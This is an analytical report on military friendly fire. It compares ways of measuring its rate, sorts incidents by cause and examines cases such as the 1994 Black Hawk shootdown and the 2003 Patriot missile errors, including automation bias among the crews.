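| Share of combat deaths | 35 of 148 Americans killed | 24% | How much of the death toll would disappear if friendly fire stopped? |
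| Share of casualties | 107 of 615 Americans killed or wounded | 17% | How much of the total harm would disappear? |
| Share of all casualties that American fire inflicted | 107 of about 20,100 | 0.5% | When American fire hits someone, how often is it a friend? |
| Incidents per battalion-day (British) | 20 in 87 | 0.23 | How many incidents should a commander expect from a given amount of fighting? |

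The US Army preferred the third measure. *Introduction and Historical Perspective*, the opening chapter of a 1992 newsletter from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, argues that failures of fire control should be compared with everything American fire hit, including a "conservative" 20,000 enemy casualties. This gives a rate under 1 per cent. The Army had an obvious interest in such a low figure when newspapers were printing 24 per cent, but the argument has merit, because a force that fires more has more chances to make mistakes.

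But the measure depends on the number of enemy casualties, which the force doing the counting can rarely establish. Steinweg found that estimates for the Korean War ranged from one to three enemy casualties for each friendly casualty. He also points out that many enemy casualties were never in a position to be confused with friendly troops. An Iraqi soldier bombed 200 miles behind the lines adds to the denominator, although no American tank crew had to decide whether to shoot at him. More such bombing would lower the percentage even if tank crews were no more careful.

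The Office of Technology Assessment thought the best measure depended on the war. Against an equal enemy, the side that loses forces faster may be defeated, so it makes sense to compare friendly fire with the damage done to the enemy. In a war that a country is sure to win if it accepts the losses, the main concern is how many of its own people will die, so the share of its casualties caused by friendly fire is more useful.

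A buyer of a new weapon needs to know the chance of a mistake each time the weapon has an opportunity to fire, and neither of these measures quite gives that. The battalion-day is a crude substitute. The Army newsletter suggested that the number of engagements might predict friendly fire better than the number of casualties does. Hardly anyone counts engagements in war, but training centres count them in exercises.

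### Rates from mock battles

At the National Training Center in California, a computer logs laser shots and hits by visiting units and their opponents. Goldsmith (1986) searched the records of 83 battles there for *Applying the National Training Center Experience*, a study for the think tank RAND. Each battle was fought by a battalion-sized force with about 100 vehicles fitted with tracking equipment. He found 18 cases in which the visitors "killed" one of their own vehicles.

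The record is incomplete because the computer could identify a shooter only by matching the radio signal from a gun with the signal from the vehicle hit, which it did for about 60 per cent of kills at best. Most infantry weapons did not register. Goldsmith estimated that 1 to 3 per cent of the visitors' losses came from their own side, depending on how many matches the system had missed. In observers' hand-written records from another 40 battles, friendly fire caused 2.5 per cent of vehicle losses, or roughly one of the 42 or so vehicles lost per battle.

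Later figures from the same centre are much higher, largely because they use different denominators. The Army newsletter reports a study of computer records from 1986 to 1990 in which about 5 per cent of the *hits* by visiting units were on friends and, under some conditions, as many as 10.9 per cent of the *shots* were at friends. Steinweg treats 11 per cent as the average over all missions, with a range from 5.6 per cent when units defended a sector to 25.4 per cent in deliberate attacks.

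The 11 per cent average does not fit the other results. About half of the shots at friends hit, so if 11 per cent of all shots had been at friends, friends would have made up at least 6 per cent of all hits, even if every shot at the enemy had hit. Many shots at the enemy surely missed, which would have put the share well above the reported 5 per cent. It is safer to read 10.9 per cent as a high value, as the newsletter does, than as an average. The National Audit Office reported a similar number for British exercises, in which some 12 per cent of ground engagements potentially involved friendly fire.

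Staff had to simulate artillery by hand, judging where each salvo would have landed. Goldsmith found that about 3 per cent of artillery missions in 116 battles hit friendly forces. Only a third hit or came near the enemy, so about one in ten of the missions that hit anyone hit friendly forces. The rate of friendly fire varied more between units than between types of battle. One unit hit its own side in two of its eight battles, and another did so in all six of its battles.

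Soldiers in a mock battle are not afraid of dying, which may make them calmer or more reckless than in war. Gadsden and Outteridge add that exercise planners sometimes put friendly vehicles in front of crews on purpose, and that some soldiers may deliberately fire their lasers at someone they argued with in the bar the night before. At the California centre, most battalions fought alone, without neighbouring units they could mistake for the enemy, and they seldom fought at night. Britain's defence ministry keeps its exercise data separate from its operational data because it believes people behave differently in training. The Public Accounts Committee worried that the ministry would miss lessons as a result.

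Both positions are partly right. The absolute rates from the exercises should not be applied to war, since nobody knows how they relate to wartime rates. Comparisons within the exercises are more trustworthy, because most of the artificial conditions apply to both sides of the comparison. Eight of the 18 kills in Goldsmith's study came in 11 night attacks, and none came in the 11 battles in which the visitors defended a fixed position. Differences this large suggest that a single rate for "combat" averages over situations with very different risks.

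The exercises also show that the rate can change quickly. At the Army's training centre for light infantry, friendly fire, mostly from artillery and mortars, caused about 7 per cent of casualties in the year before a July 1990 study. By 1992 friendly fire had fallen by about 40 per cent. Observers credited commanders who checked for friendly troops before approving each artillery mission.

### Firing rules and the choice of a rate

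A force can reduce friendly fire by requiring its troops to be surer of a target before they shoot, but then some enemies survive long enough to shoot first. The Office of Technology Assessment drew this tradeoff as a pair of curves. As the rules for firing become stricter, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise. Total losses fall at first and then rise.

Total losses are lowest at the point where a slightly stricter rule would save as many people from friendly fire as it would lose to the enemy. Some friendly fire normally remains at that point, and a force that tried to eliminate it would lose more people overall. This logic is hard to dispute, but the curves are a sketch and not a fit to data, so they do not show where the lowest point lies in any real war.

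Infantry officers have made the same calculation more roughly. One who served in Vietnam told Shrader that he commonly accepted up to 5 per cent casualties from his own artillery during an assault, because the shelling kept the enemy's heads down until the last moment. He expected the enemy to inflict another 5 per cent if the shelling continued, and 15 per cent if it stopped early. On his figures, continuing the shelling reduced total casualties from 15 to 10 per cent but raised the share caused by friendly fire from zero to half.

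Forces do not always find the best balance between speed and caution. The Office of Technology Assessment found that many American crews who hit friendly forces in 1991 had been in no immediate danger and could have taken longer to decide, because their weapons greatly outranged the Iraqis'. Stricter rules might have saved lives, but they might also have slowed the advance enough for Iraqi forces to escape encirclement, so even with hindsight it is unclear whether they would have been better. The high tempo that Syms blames for the British friendly fire rate in Kuwait was also partly a choice to favor speed over caution.

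Air defence gives the clearest examples. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft controlled the sky so completely that commanders could set very restrictive rules for firing at aircraft, and American forces shot down none of their own planes. According to the Army newsletter, this was due to the restraint of the air defence crews, since pilots widely ignored the procedures meant to keep them safe, and that restraint probably would not have held against a serious enemy air force. In Kosovo in 1999, Britain limited the use of its ground-based air defences to reduce the risk to friendly aircraft, which also made the defences less effective. A low friendly fire rate under such rules is weak evidence about how the same weapons would perform under looser ones.

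## Why do people fire on their own side?

Even under strict firing rules, a crew will hold fire for a friend only if it suspects one may be there. In many incidents, the crew had no such suspicion. Someone had failed to pass on the positions of units, and the crew saw something hard to identify and took it for the enemy it expected. Analysts who have sorted past incidents by cause repeatedly find versions of this sequence, and much less often find broken equipment. The causes matter for forecasting as well as prevention, because a past rate is a good guide to future incidents only while the conditions that produced it last.

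### Three counts of causes

The British catalogue, which has the largest sample, sorts causes into nine categories, plus one for "unknown", and can assign an incident to more than one. Syms reports that errors of command and control, the directing and coordinating of units, contributed to 37 per cent of known events. In 40 per cent, the shooter failed to recognise the target's physical features or had no means of doing so. The two problems often occurred together. The average event had about 1.5 recorded causes, so these two categories made up roughly half of all recorded causes. Syms considers 1.5 a serious underestimate, because the catalogue covers many incidents in little depth and closer research on an incident tends to reveal more causes.

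A US Army review covered 58 incidents of direct fire, meaning fire aimed at a target the shooter can see, from the Second World War to Vietnam. The reviewers blamed poor coordination for 45 per cent, misidentification for 26 per cent and inexperience for 19 per cent. Those shares work out to 26, 15 and 11 incidents, with six left over, so the reviewers apparently assigned each incident only one main cause. Because the sample is small, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from 33 to 58 per cent for coordination and 16 to 38 per cent for misidentification.

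Gadsden and Outteridge describe a close analysis of ten incidents from the 1991 Gulf War, northern Iraq in 1994 and the Iraq campaign of 2003. The analysts chose these incidents because detailed reports existed, usually from boards of inquiry. For each incident, they built a timeline and listed every contributing factor, however minor. They found 200 factors in all and assigned each to one of twelve categories.

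| Category | Examples | Factors found |
|---|---|---|
| Communications and information | Failure to share information, language barriers | 42 |
| Command and control | Orders, briefings, planning | 27 |
| Procedures | Rules of engagement, fire control, navigation | 27 |
| Misidentification | Features or actions of the target, restricted vision | 25 |
| Cognitive factors | Expectation, workload, attention | 22 |
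| Teamwork | Roles, leadership | 15 |
| Preparation before deployment | Training, rehearsals | 14 |
| Situational awareness | What a person or group knows about its surroundings | 10 |
| Physical and physiological factors | Fatigue, stress, fear | 9 |
| Equipment and technology | Breakdowns, misuse, reliance on technology | 5 |
| Environment | Weather, terrain, extreme range | 3 |
| Layout of the vehicle or aircraft | Position of crew and controls | 1 |

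The analysts warned that the sorting was subjective. The figure for situational awareness is low partly because they often filed such problems under a more specific heading, such as information sharing. The table also counts how often each type of problem appeared, not how much it mattered. For example, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the jet's faulty IFF was one factor among many, but a working IFF would have kept the battery from classing the jet as a threat.

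### Why the percentages disagree

Misidentification is a slightly more common cause of friendly fire than command and control failures in the British catalogue, but coordination failures are much more common than misidentification in the Army's review. Different counting rules could explain this entire disagreement.

Take 100 imaginary incidents. In 25 of them the only fault was poor coordination, in another 25 it was only poor identification, and in 20 the first fault led to the second. The other 30 had unrelated causes. Three analysts could read the same files and publish these results:

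| Rule for counting | Coordination | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| Count every cause | 45% | 45% |
| Count only the earliest cause | 45% | 25% |
| Count only the last cause before the shot | 25% | 45% |

How a study groups causes has just as large an effect. Syms notes that some studies "lump" causes together and others "split" them. In the ten-incident study, misidentification accounts for only an eighth of the factors, largely because the study divides the rest so finely. Merging communications, command and control, and teamwork into one "coordination" category gives 42 per cent. Replacing teamwork with procedures gives 48 per cent. Both figures are close to the Army's 45, but this means little because nothing in the data determines which categories to merge.

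If friendly fire means attacking a friend in the belief that it is an enemy, somebody has misidentified something in every case. A figure of 26 or 40 per cent for misidentification can therefore only count the cases in which an analyst thought the difficulty of recognising the target deserved a separate mention.

For the same reason, the percentages do not show how many incidents a remedy would prevent, which was the question the British catalogue was meant to help answer. In the imaginary example, perfect coordination alone would prevent 45 incidents, as would perfect identification alone. Together they would prevent 70 rather than 90, because 20 of the incidents needed both faults and either remedy would have stopped them.

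The studies differ most strikingly in the number of causes they list per incident, which is 1.5 in the catalogue and 20 in the ten-incident study. Both describe the same kind of event, but a board of inquiry interviews witnesses for weeks, whereas a military history may give the incident a paragraph. Only very small samples of friendly fire have detailed accounts of each incident. Even so, all three counts put failures to coordinate and to identify among the most common causes, and that finding probably does not depend on the method.

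### From a missing message to a shot

The British compilers also read enough accounts to see the order in which things went wrong. Syms describes a common pattern in which poor command, control and communications lead to poor combat identification. Two British incidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how this happens.

On 25 March, on the outskirts of Basra, the commander of a Challenger 2 tank saw hot spots across the landscape and took them for enemy soldiers. He got permission to fire. The first shell landed near two other British tanks and injured several of their crew. A few minutes later one of those tanks reversed, and the firing crew mistook it for an enemy vehicle. Their second shell hit the other tank and killed two men.

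The board of inquiry traced the mistake back to planning. Brigade staff had not known about a dam in the area, which was on one series of maps but not another. They could have used it as a landmark to make their orders clearer. Boundaries between units had moved, and nobody had briefed the changes properly. The troops reported the hot spots by radio without grid references until the final report. The tank's instruments were also slightly inaccurate. If the crew had plotted the target accurately, they would have seen that it was on the friendly side of a canal. They also failed to complete the normal steps for identifying a target, but by then they were looking at blurred shapes in a place where they believed only enemies could be.

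Expectation played a more obvious part five days later on the Al Faw peninsula. The crew of a Royal Marines landing craft came under fire and reported an unidentified boat heading for British troops at a river crossing. Later, a second Marine landing craft came down the river towards the same troops. Its crew had lowered the mast and flag to make the boat harder to see, which also made it harder to recognise. The troops, who already believed that a hostile boat was nearby, fired missiles and machine guns at the landing craft, killing one marine.

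A sensible observer who expects an enemy can mistake a friendly vehicle for one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a crew believes from its briefing that 99 in 100 of the vehicles ahead are hostile. It then notices a detail on one of them that is four times as common on friendly vehicles as on enemy ones. The odds that the vehicle is an enemy fall from 99 to 1 to about 25 to 1, so the crew should still be 96 per cent sure that it is hostile. If the crew had believed that half the vehicles were friendly, the same detail would have cut the probability of an enemy to 20 per cent.

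In both cases the crew sees the same thing and reasons correctly, so the difference comes from the briefing. A missing message about friendly positions therefore leaves a gap in the crew's knowledge and also makes what they see weaker evidence. Better sights help, but what they show has to be very strong evidence to outweigh a confident and wrong briefing. Requiring a superior to approve the shot adds very little protection if he has heard the same briefing.

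### Reason's model of accidents

British analysts of friendly fire took their main explanatory model from James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine. He pictured an organisation's safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each of which stops most errors but has holes. Some holes are latent faults, which can sit harmlessly in the system for months, like the dam missing from a map. Others are active errors that someone makes on the day, like skipping a step in identifying a target. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

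The model helps counter the habit of blaming whoever fired. It also explains how an army can have serious faults for a long time but few incidents, since the faults hurt people only in combination. Syms also thinks it supports his view that old wars are a good guide to new ones.

The Swiss cheese model is limited as an explanation because it fits every accident after the fact. An investigator who looks for holes in the safeguards will find them, and would probably find many of the same holes on a day when nobody fired at a friend. Learning which holes matter would require examining uneventful missions with the same care, which boards of inquiry do not do. The model also does not include the probability that each safeguard fails, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate of friendly fire.

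The picture of separate slices can mislead more dangerously when the holes have a common cause. Suppose four safeguards each fail on one mission in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together on one mission in 10,000. But if planners leave a friendly flight off the schedule on one mission in a hundred, and that omission defeats all four safeguards, they fail together about a hundred times as often, even though each safeguard, tested alone, still fails one time in ten.

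### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The passengers included American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. Several official inquiries examined the case, and it was one of the ten cases in the British study's sample.

The aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which had protected Iraq's Kurds since 1991 by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the north of the country. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the system was supposed to work. The F-15s were to enter the zone before any other aircraft and search it for hostile ones. An AWACS, a large radar plane, flew over Turkey to warn and direct the others. An officer aboard, called the Airborne Command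 Element, represented the commander of the air operation.

The AWACS crew knew that the helicopters were already in the zone that morning, but the fighter pilots did not. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the order listing the day's flights contained no details of the helicopter flight. A pilot who believes his is the first friendly aircraft in a closed zone has good reason to suspect any other aircraft he meets there.

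The pilots picked up two radar contacts and, by their account, tried to identify them electronically without success. They reported the contacts to the AWACS crew twice, but nobody in the crew mentioned the Black Hawks. Each pilot then made a single pass to look at the helicopters, but too fast and from too far away to have much chance of seeing their markings. The lead pilot decided they were Hinds, a Soviet-designed type that Iraq flew. His wingman could not positively identify them but did not say so.

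The Air Force's accident board, which had 42 days to investigate, described a chain of events that began when headquarters gave its components unclear guidance. The components misunderstood their responsibilities, and nobody integrated the Army's helicopter flights with the Air Force's operations. The AWACS crew made mistakes, and the two pilots made the last ones. An analyst who allows only one cause per incident could justifiably classify this one as either a coordination failure or a misidentification.

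Three years later GAO accepted most of that account but found significant errors and omissions. It found that the board's president was wrong to conclude that the fighters received no electronic reply because the helicopters were using the wrong identification code. The board had also repeated a senior commander's testimony that the officer serving as Airborne Command Element had no authority to stop the engagement, although other witnesses, including the director of operations, had told the board otherwise. The board's report also left out the pilots' duty to tell this officer about any unknown aircraft. Its members had decided that the omission made no great difference because the officer knew about the interception anyway.

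The two main explanations of the shootdown disagree about that last point. A representative of the board told GAO that contacting the Airborne Command Element "may not have been common practice". But about a week before the shootdown, the director of operations had reminded fighter pilots that they had to do it. The reminder came after F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off from an Iraqi aircraft that might have been bait for a trap. Officials from the operation told GAO that the F-15 pilots lacked discipline at the time. The officials also saw no reason for the hurry to shoot. On this view, the shootdown was largely the fault of people who broke rules they knew.

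Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour and himself a victim of friendly fire, gave a different explanation in a book about the case. He examined the pilots, the AWACS crew and the organisation separately and found that people at each level had behaved much as one would expect. He called what connected the levels "practical drift", the slow separation of daily practice from written procedure. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work, and for a long time nothing goes wrong because the units rarely depend on one another. When they eventually do, each assumes that the others still follow the rules as written.

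Snook also criticised the idea that more people make a system safer. Several people in the air that morning could have prevented the shootdown. But when many people share responsibility, each can feel less responsible and can mistake a colleague's silence for agreement. The lead pilot, a captain, took his wingman's silence as agreement, and may have found it more reassuring because the wingman was a lieutenant colonel.

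The two explanations overlap, since pilots who stop reporting to the command officer can be described as either undisciplined or drifting. The recent reminder counts against the idea that everyone had forgotten the written rule. But poor discipline among F-15 pilots cannot explain why the AWACS crew said nothing, or why the flight order lacked the details of a flight that carried senior officers. Snook's account explains more of the facts but is harder to test, because every large organisation drifts to some extent and most never have an accident like this one.

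If Snook is right, a long safe record is weaker evidence than it looks, because drift increases the risk even while no accidents occur. Most simple statistics on rare accidents assume that the risk is constant, and on that assumption three years without a shootdown suggest a low rate for the fourth.

Training may have mattered too. In 1993 the Secretary of the Air Force wrote that peacekeeping flights required no special training and that "pre-mission briefings are sufficient". Eflein calls those words "fatally inaccurate" in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*.

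Investigators examined the conduct of 14 officers for possible offences. A court-martial acquitted the only one who stood trial. Of the others, one received a formal reprimand as punishment, nine received administrative letters, and three faced no action. The military also took hundreds of corrective steps, including adding the Black Hawks' flight times to the daily order, which was an easy fix for the first failure in the sequence.

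### Four fighters lost in 2026

Friendly fire destroyed three American fighters in March 2026 and apparently brought down a fourth in December, all during the war with Iran. No investigation of either event had published its findings by early December, so their causes are much less certain than those of the 1994 shootdown.

The March losses happened over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time on the 2nd. The basic official account is a press release from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It does not name the weapon, and "air defences" could mean a missile battery on the ground or a fighter on patrol.

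Everything more specific comes from the press. TWZ (2026), a defence news site, relays a *Wall Street Journal* story citing three people familiar with initial reports, who said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had hit all three jets with three missiles. TWZ could not confirm this but found it plausible. The visible damage and the survival of all six crew members suggested small missiles fired from behind, and the crews would have had no warning of heat-seeking missiles. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, whose sources believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Both outlets' sources may have relied on the same early reports.

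In June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three pilots who claimed to have caused the confusion. They said they had flown two F-5s to Kuwait at under 50 feet to bomb an American base, and that the raid led a Kuwaiti pilot to fire on the F-15s. They had an obvious reason to claim credit. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports their story and describes the claim about a single F/A-18 as still uncorroborated. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, attributes the three losses to friendly fire but does not give a cause or identify who fired.

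Anyone using the case to forecast needs to know who fired. If a pilot fired each missile, the losses were a human mistake made in the air, like those of the Black Hawks. If a ground battery fired, investigators would need to find out what information its software had given the crew. One pilot with one wrong belief could have destroyed all three aircraft, and in that case counting three independent mistakes would make the evidence look stronger than it is. By October the Congressional Research Service listed four F-15Es as destroyed in the war, three of them by friendly fire, but that 75 per cent share may come from a single misjudgement.

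The fourth fighter, an F-16, went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December. Lee (2026), in *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz*, reports that the United States first treated the loss as a probable Iranian missile attack. Iran's armed forces said another American F-16 had hit it, while a semi-official Iranian news agency credited Iranian air defences.

Two days later, CENTCOM said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). It added that Iranian drones and missiles had been threatening ships and American forces in the area beforehand, and that a full investigation was under way. It did not identify the type of aircraft responsible. It was still unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16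 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

The early suspicion of Iran shows how friendly fire can be mistakenly recorded as enemy fire. i24NEWS's *US military examines possible friendly fire in F-16 crash off Oman* (2026) reports that, before CENTCOM's assessment, unnamed American officials told CNN they were already looking into friendly fire but had not settled on a cause. Analysts had detected no flashes on the ground suggesting Iranian fire, and in intercepted messages Iranian officials asked one another who had brought the jet down. If the US military had had less surveillance, or Iran had been more eager to claim the kill, the crash might still be attributed to Iran.

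One official also told CNN that near misses between friendly forces had been common around the strait, because crews struggle to tell aircraft from the drones and missiles flying nearby. If so, crews made many more mistakes than the one involving the F-16. Nobody has published a count of those near misses, or of the times crews saw an unknown object and correctly held their fire.

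## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three people aboard. Both times, the crew's screens showed the friendly jet as an incoming enemy missile. The crews had about a minute at most to check, and the Army had trained them to trust the software.

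### How a battery decides to fire

Patriot is an American ground-based system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Texas television station, describes two soldiers sitting side by side in the control station. One is the officer in control, and the other is an assistant who selects objects on the radar screen to start identifying them. A battalion command post directs several batteries.

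When the radar detects and follows an object, the computer builds a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. The computer compares the flight path and other features, including any IFF reply, with stored criteria and labels the object with a symbol on the screen. The crew should then consider information the radar cannot supply, such as knowledge of friendly flights, and apply the rules of engagement.

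In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, as Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In automatic mode, which is a form of supervised operation, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Each launcher has a separate setting, and a launcher on standby will not fire until someone returns it to ready.

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for intercepting Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, an occasional mistaken shot would hardly have mattered. Patriot works much lower, in air full of friendly planes, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every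 step, so in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army came out of the war with great confidence in the mode.

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the Patriot batteries were in the Gulf in 2003 to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range rockets. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. A crew that recognised an object as an aircraft, even an unknown one, would therefore normally have had no reason to fire. The fatal errors were in classifying the type of object, a step that came before deciding whether it was friendly.

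### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF board of inquiry.

Ground crew tested the jet's encrypted Mode 4 IFF before the flight and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the IFF answered any query during the mission. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The navigator checked the switches at the proper times, and they were in the right positions. The crew therefore had no reason to use the air force's procedures for an aircraft without IFF.

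The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the machine was choosing targets. The crew lacked headquarters' wider picture of air traffic. They had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board suspected that the poor link to headquarters had made those codes harder to get.

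As a result, the battery had only one way to recognise the Tornado as friendly, and it depended on the equipment that had failed. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the case, treats this reliance on a single source as one of the main weaknesses. The crew lacked both the air picture and, probably, the second IFF code because one shipment was late.

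As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad, covering the many such missiles in use worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery. The crew queried it by IFF and got no reply, which is also what would have happened with a real missile.

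The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Although the board's summary does not specify the battery's mode, it describes the crew as making the decision and launching the missile, so formally, people shot down the Tornado. But almost everything the crew knew about the aircraft came from the computer, and their one independent check could not distinguish a missile from a jet with a transponder that wasn't working.

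The American and British investigators agreed that the crew had followed its rules. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news release, attributes the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them about the Patriot's software, rules, training, communications and IFF procedures. Each side wrote more about the other's failings, though the British also discussed their own jet's fault at length and criticised the planning of its route, because the procedures for returning to base did not take the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

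### The F-16 that fired back

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot received a warning, assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on automated systems that went wrong. The missile destroyed the radar but injured nobody, according to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides from MIT.

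This was a familiar type of human misidentification, and the Patriot battery did not fire, but its radar's behaviour helped to cause the mistake. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them. A pilot who is locked on to has to guess whether the radar belongs to an enemy about to shoot or to a friendly battery that might also fire.

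### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a human to take a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. According to Hawley, this precaution helped to cause the next shootdown.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 over south-central Iraq after a bombing raid. Intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks in the area by missiles with chemical warheads. Unnamed Army sources told Riggs that a ballistic missile then appeared on the screens of a unit called Echo Battery. The display showed a launch point in Iraq, an impact point at the battery's own position, and several batteries tracking the missile. The battalion command post saw the missile too.

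The tactical director at the command post gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, he meant only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting was keeping them from firing. Once the launchers were ready, the first one available fired, without anyone intending a launch at that moment. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

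Hawley attributes the false ballistic missile track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that switches on its own seeker near the expected target and steers into it. According to Hawley, the seeker found no missile and locked on to White's jet, which happened to be nearby.

NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a slightly different account from the military, which found that two Patriot batteries had misidentified the jet itself as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not explain why. An article in the AI Incident Database adds that the military took more than 20 months to release it.

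The two versions may describe the same event. Ding explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic missile tracks, which crews called ghosts. If White's jet caused the ghost, one investigator could reasonably say that the batteries misidentified the jet, and another could say that they fired at a false track and hit the jet by bad luck. Only the first description would count as friendly fire under a narrow definition. Better evidence is unlikely to appear, since Riggs found that none of the battalion's data recorders had been working.

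About 100 miles to the south, the F/A-18 flown by White's flight leader changed on Alpha Battery's screen from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources said that the battery had orders to launch, but its officers first examined the flight data, which can show whether an object is moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. They held their fire. The next day, Echo Battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

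False tracks had appeared before the invasion. Riggs, who was living with the battalion at the time, once saw an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, run into its operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly fired on a Navy F-18. An internal Army report later acknowledged that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war, and that nobody had told the Patriot units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines.

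### Two shootdowns in how many chances?

American batteries carried out 11 engagements in the campaign. Nine destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly jets, so 18 per cent were friendly fire (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Ding counts three of 12, or 25 per cent, by including the F-16 incident, but that does not belong in a count of Patriot engagements because the pilot did the shooting.

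The friendly fire rate can also be calculated per sortie or per battery. The Defense Science Board reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and that there were up to 40 American batteries and 22 from allied countries.

| Measure | Calculation | Shootdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Per US Patriot engagement | 2 in 11 | About 1 in 6 |
| Per day that a US battery was deployed | 2 in at most 1,200 (40 batteries for 30 days) | At least 1 in 600 |
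| Per coalition sortie | 2 in 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Per possible sighting of a friendly aircraft | 2 in about 2.5 million (41,000 sorties and 60 batteries) | About 1 in 1.2 million |

The same two events can therefore make Patriot look dangerous or extremely safe. The last row makes it look safer than it was, because it assumes that every battery could have detected every flight. The sortie figure has a similar weakness, because many aircraft never came within range of a Patriot and others passed several.

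Like a casualty share, the 18 per cent figure depends on how much the enemy did. If Iraq had fired ten times as many ballistic missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, it would have been 2 per cent. (How much anyone can infer from 2 in 11 is a separate problem, taken up later.)

The figure also combines two very different results. Of the ten tracks that American batteries engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were in fact ballistic missiles. The only track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

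False alarms were so dangerous partly because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each Iraqi missile that the Patriots engaged. If the software had mislabelled just one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missile symbols would have been friendly aircraft. According to Riggs, there were actually hundreds of false tracks. With 200, a missile symbol would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of being real. Crews learned to recognise many of the false tracks, but Riggs's sources said that the one over White's jet looked unlike any they had seen before.

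### Supervisors without the skill to overrule

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months studying the two shootdowns and concluded that the problem stemmed from choices designers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

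Armed Forces Journal describes the team's two main criticisms. The first, which the team called "undisciplined automation", was that designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to watch for mistakes, without considering whether people could do that job. The second was automation misuse by the crews, specifically automation bias.

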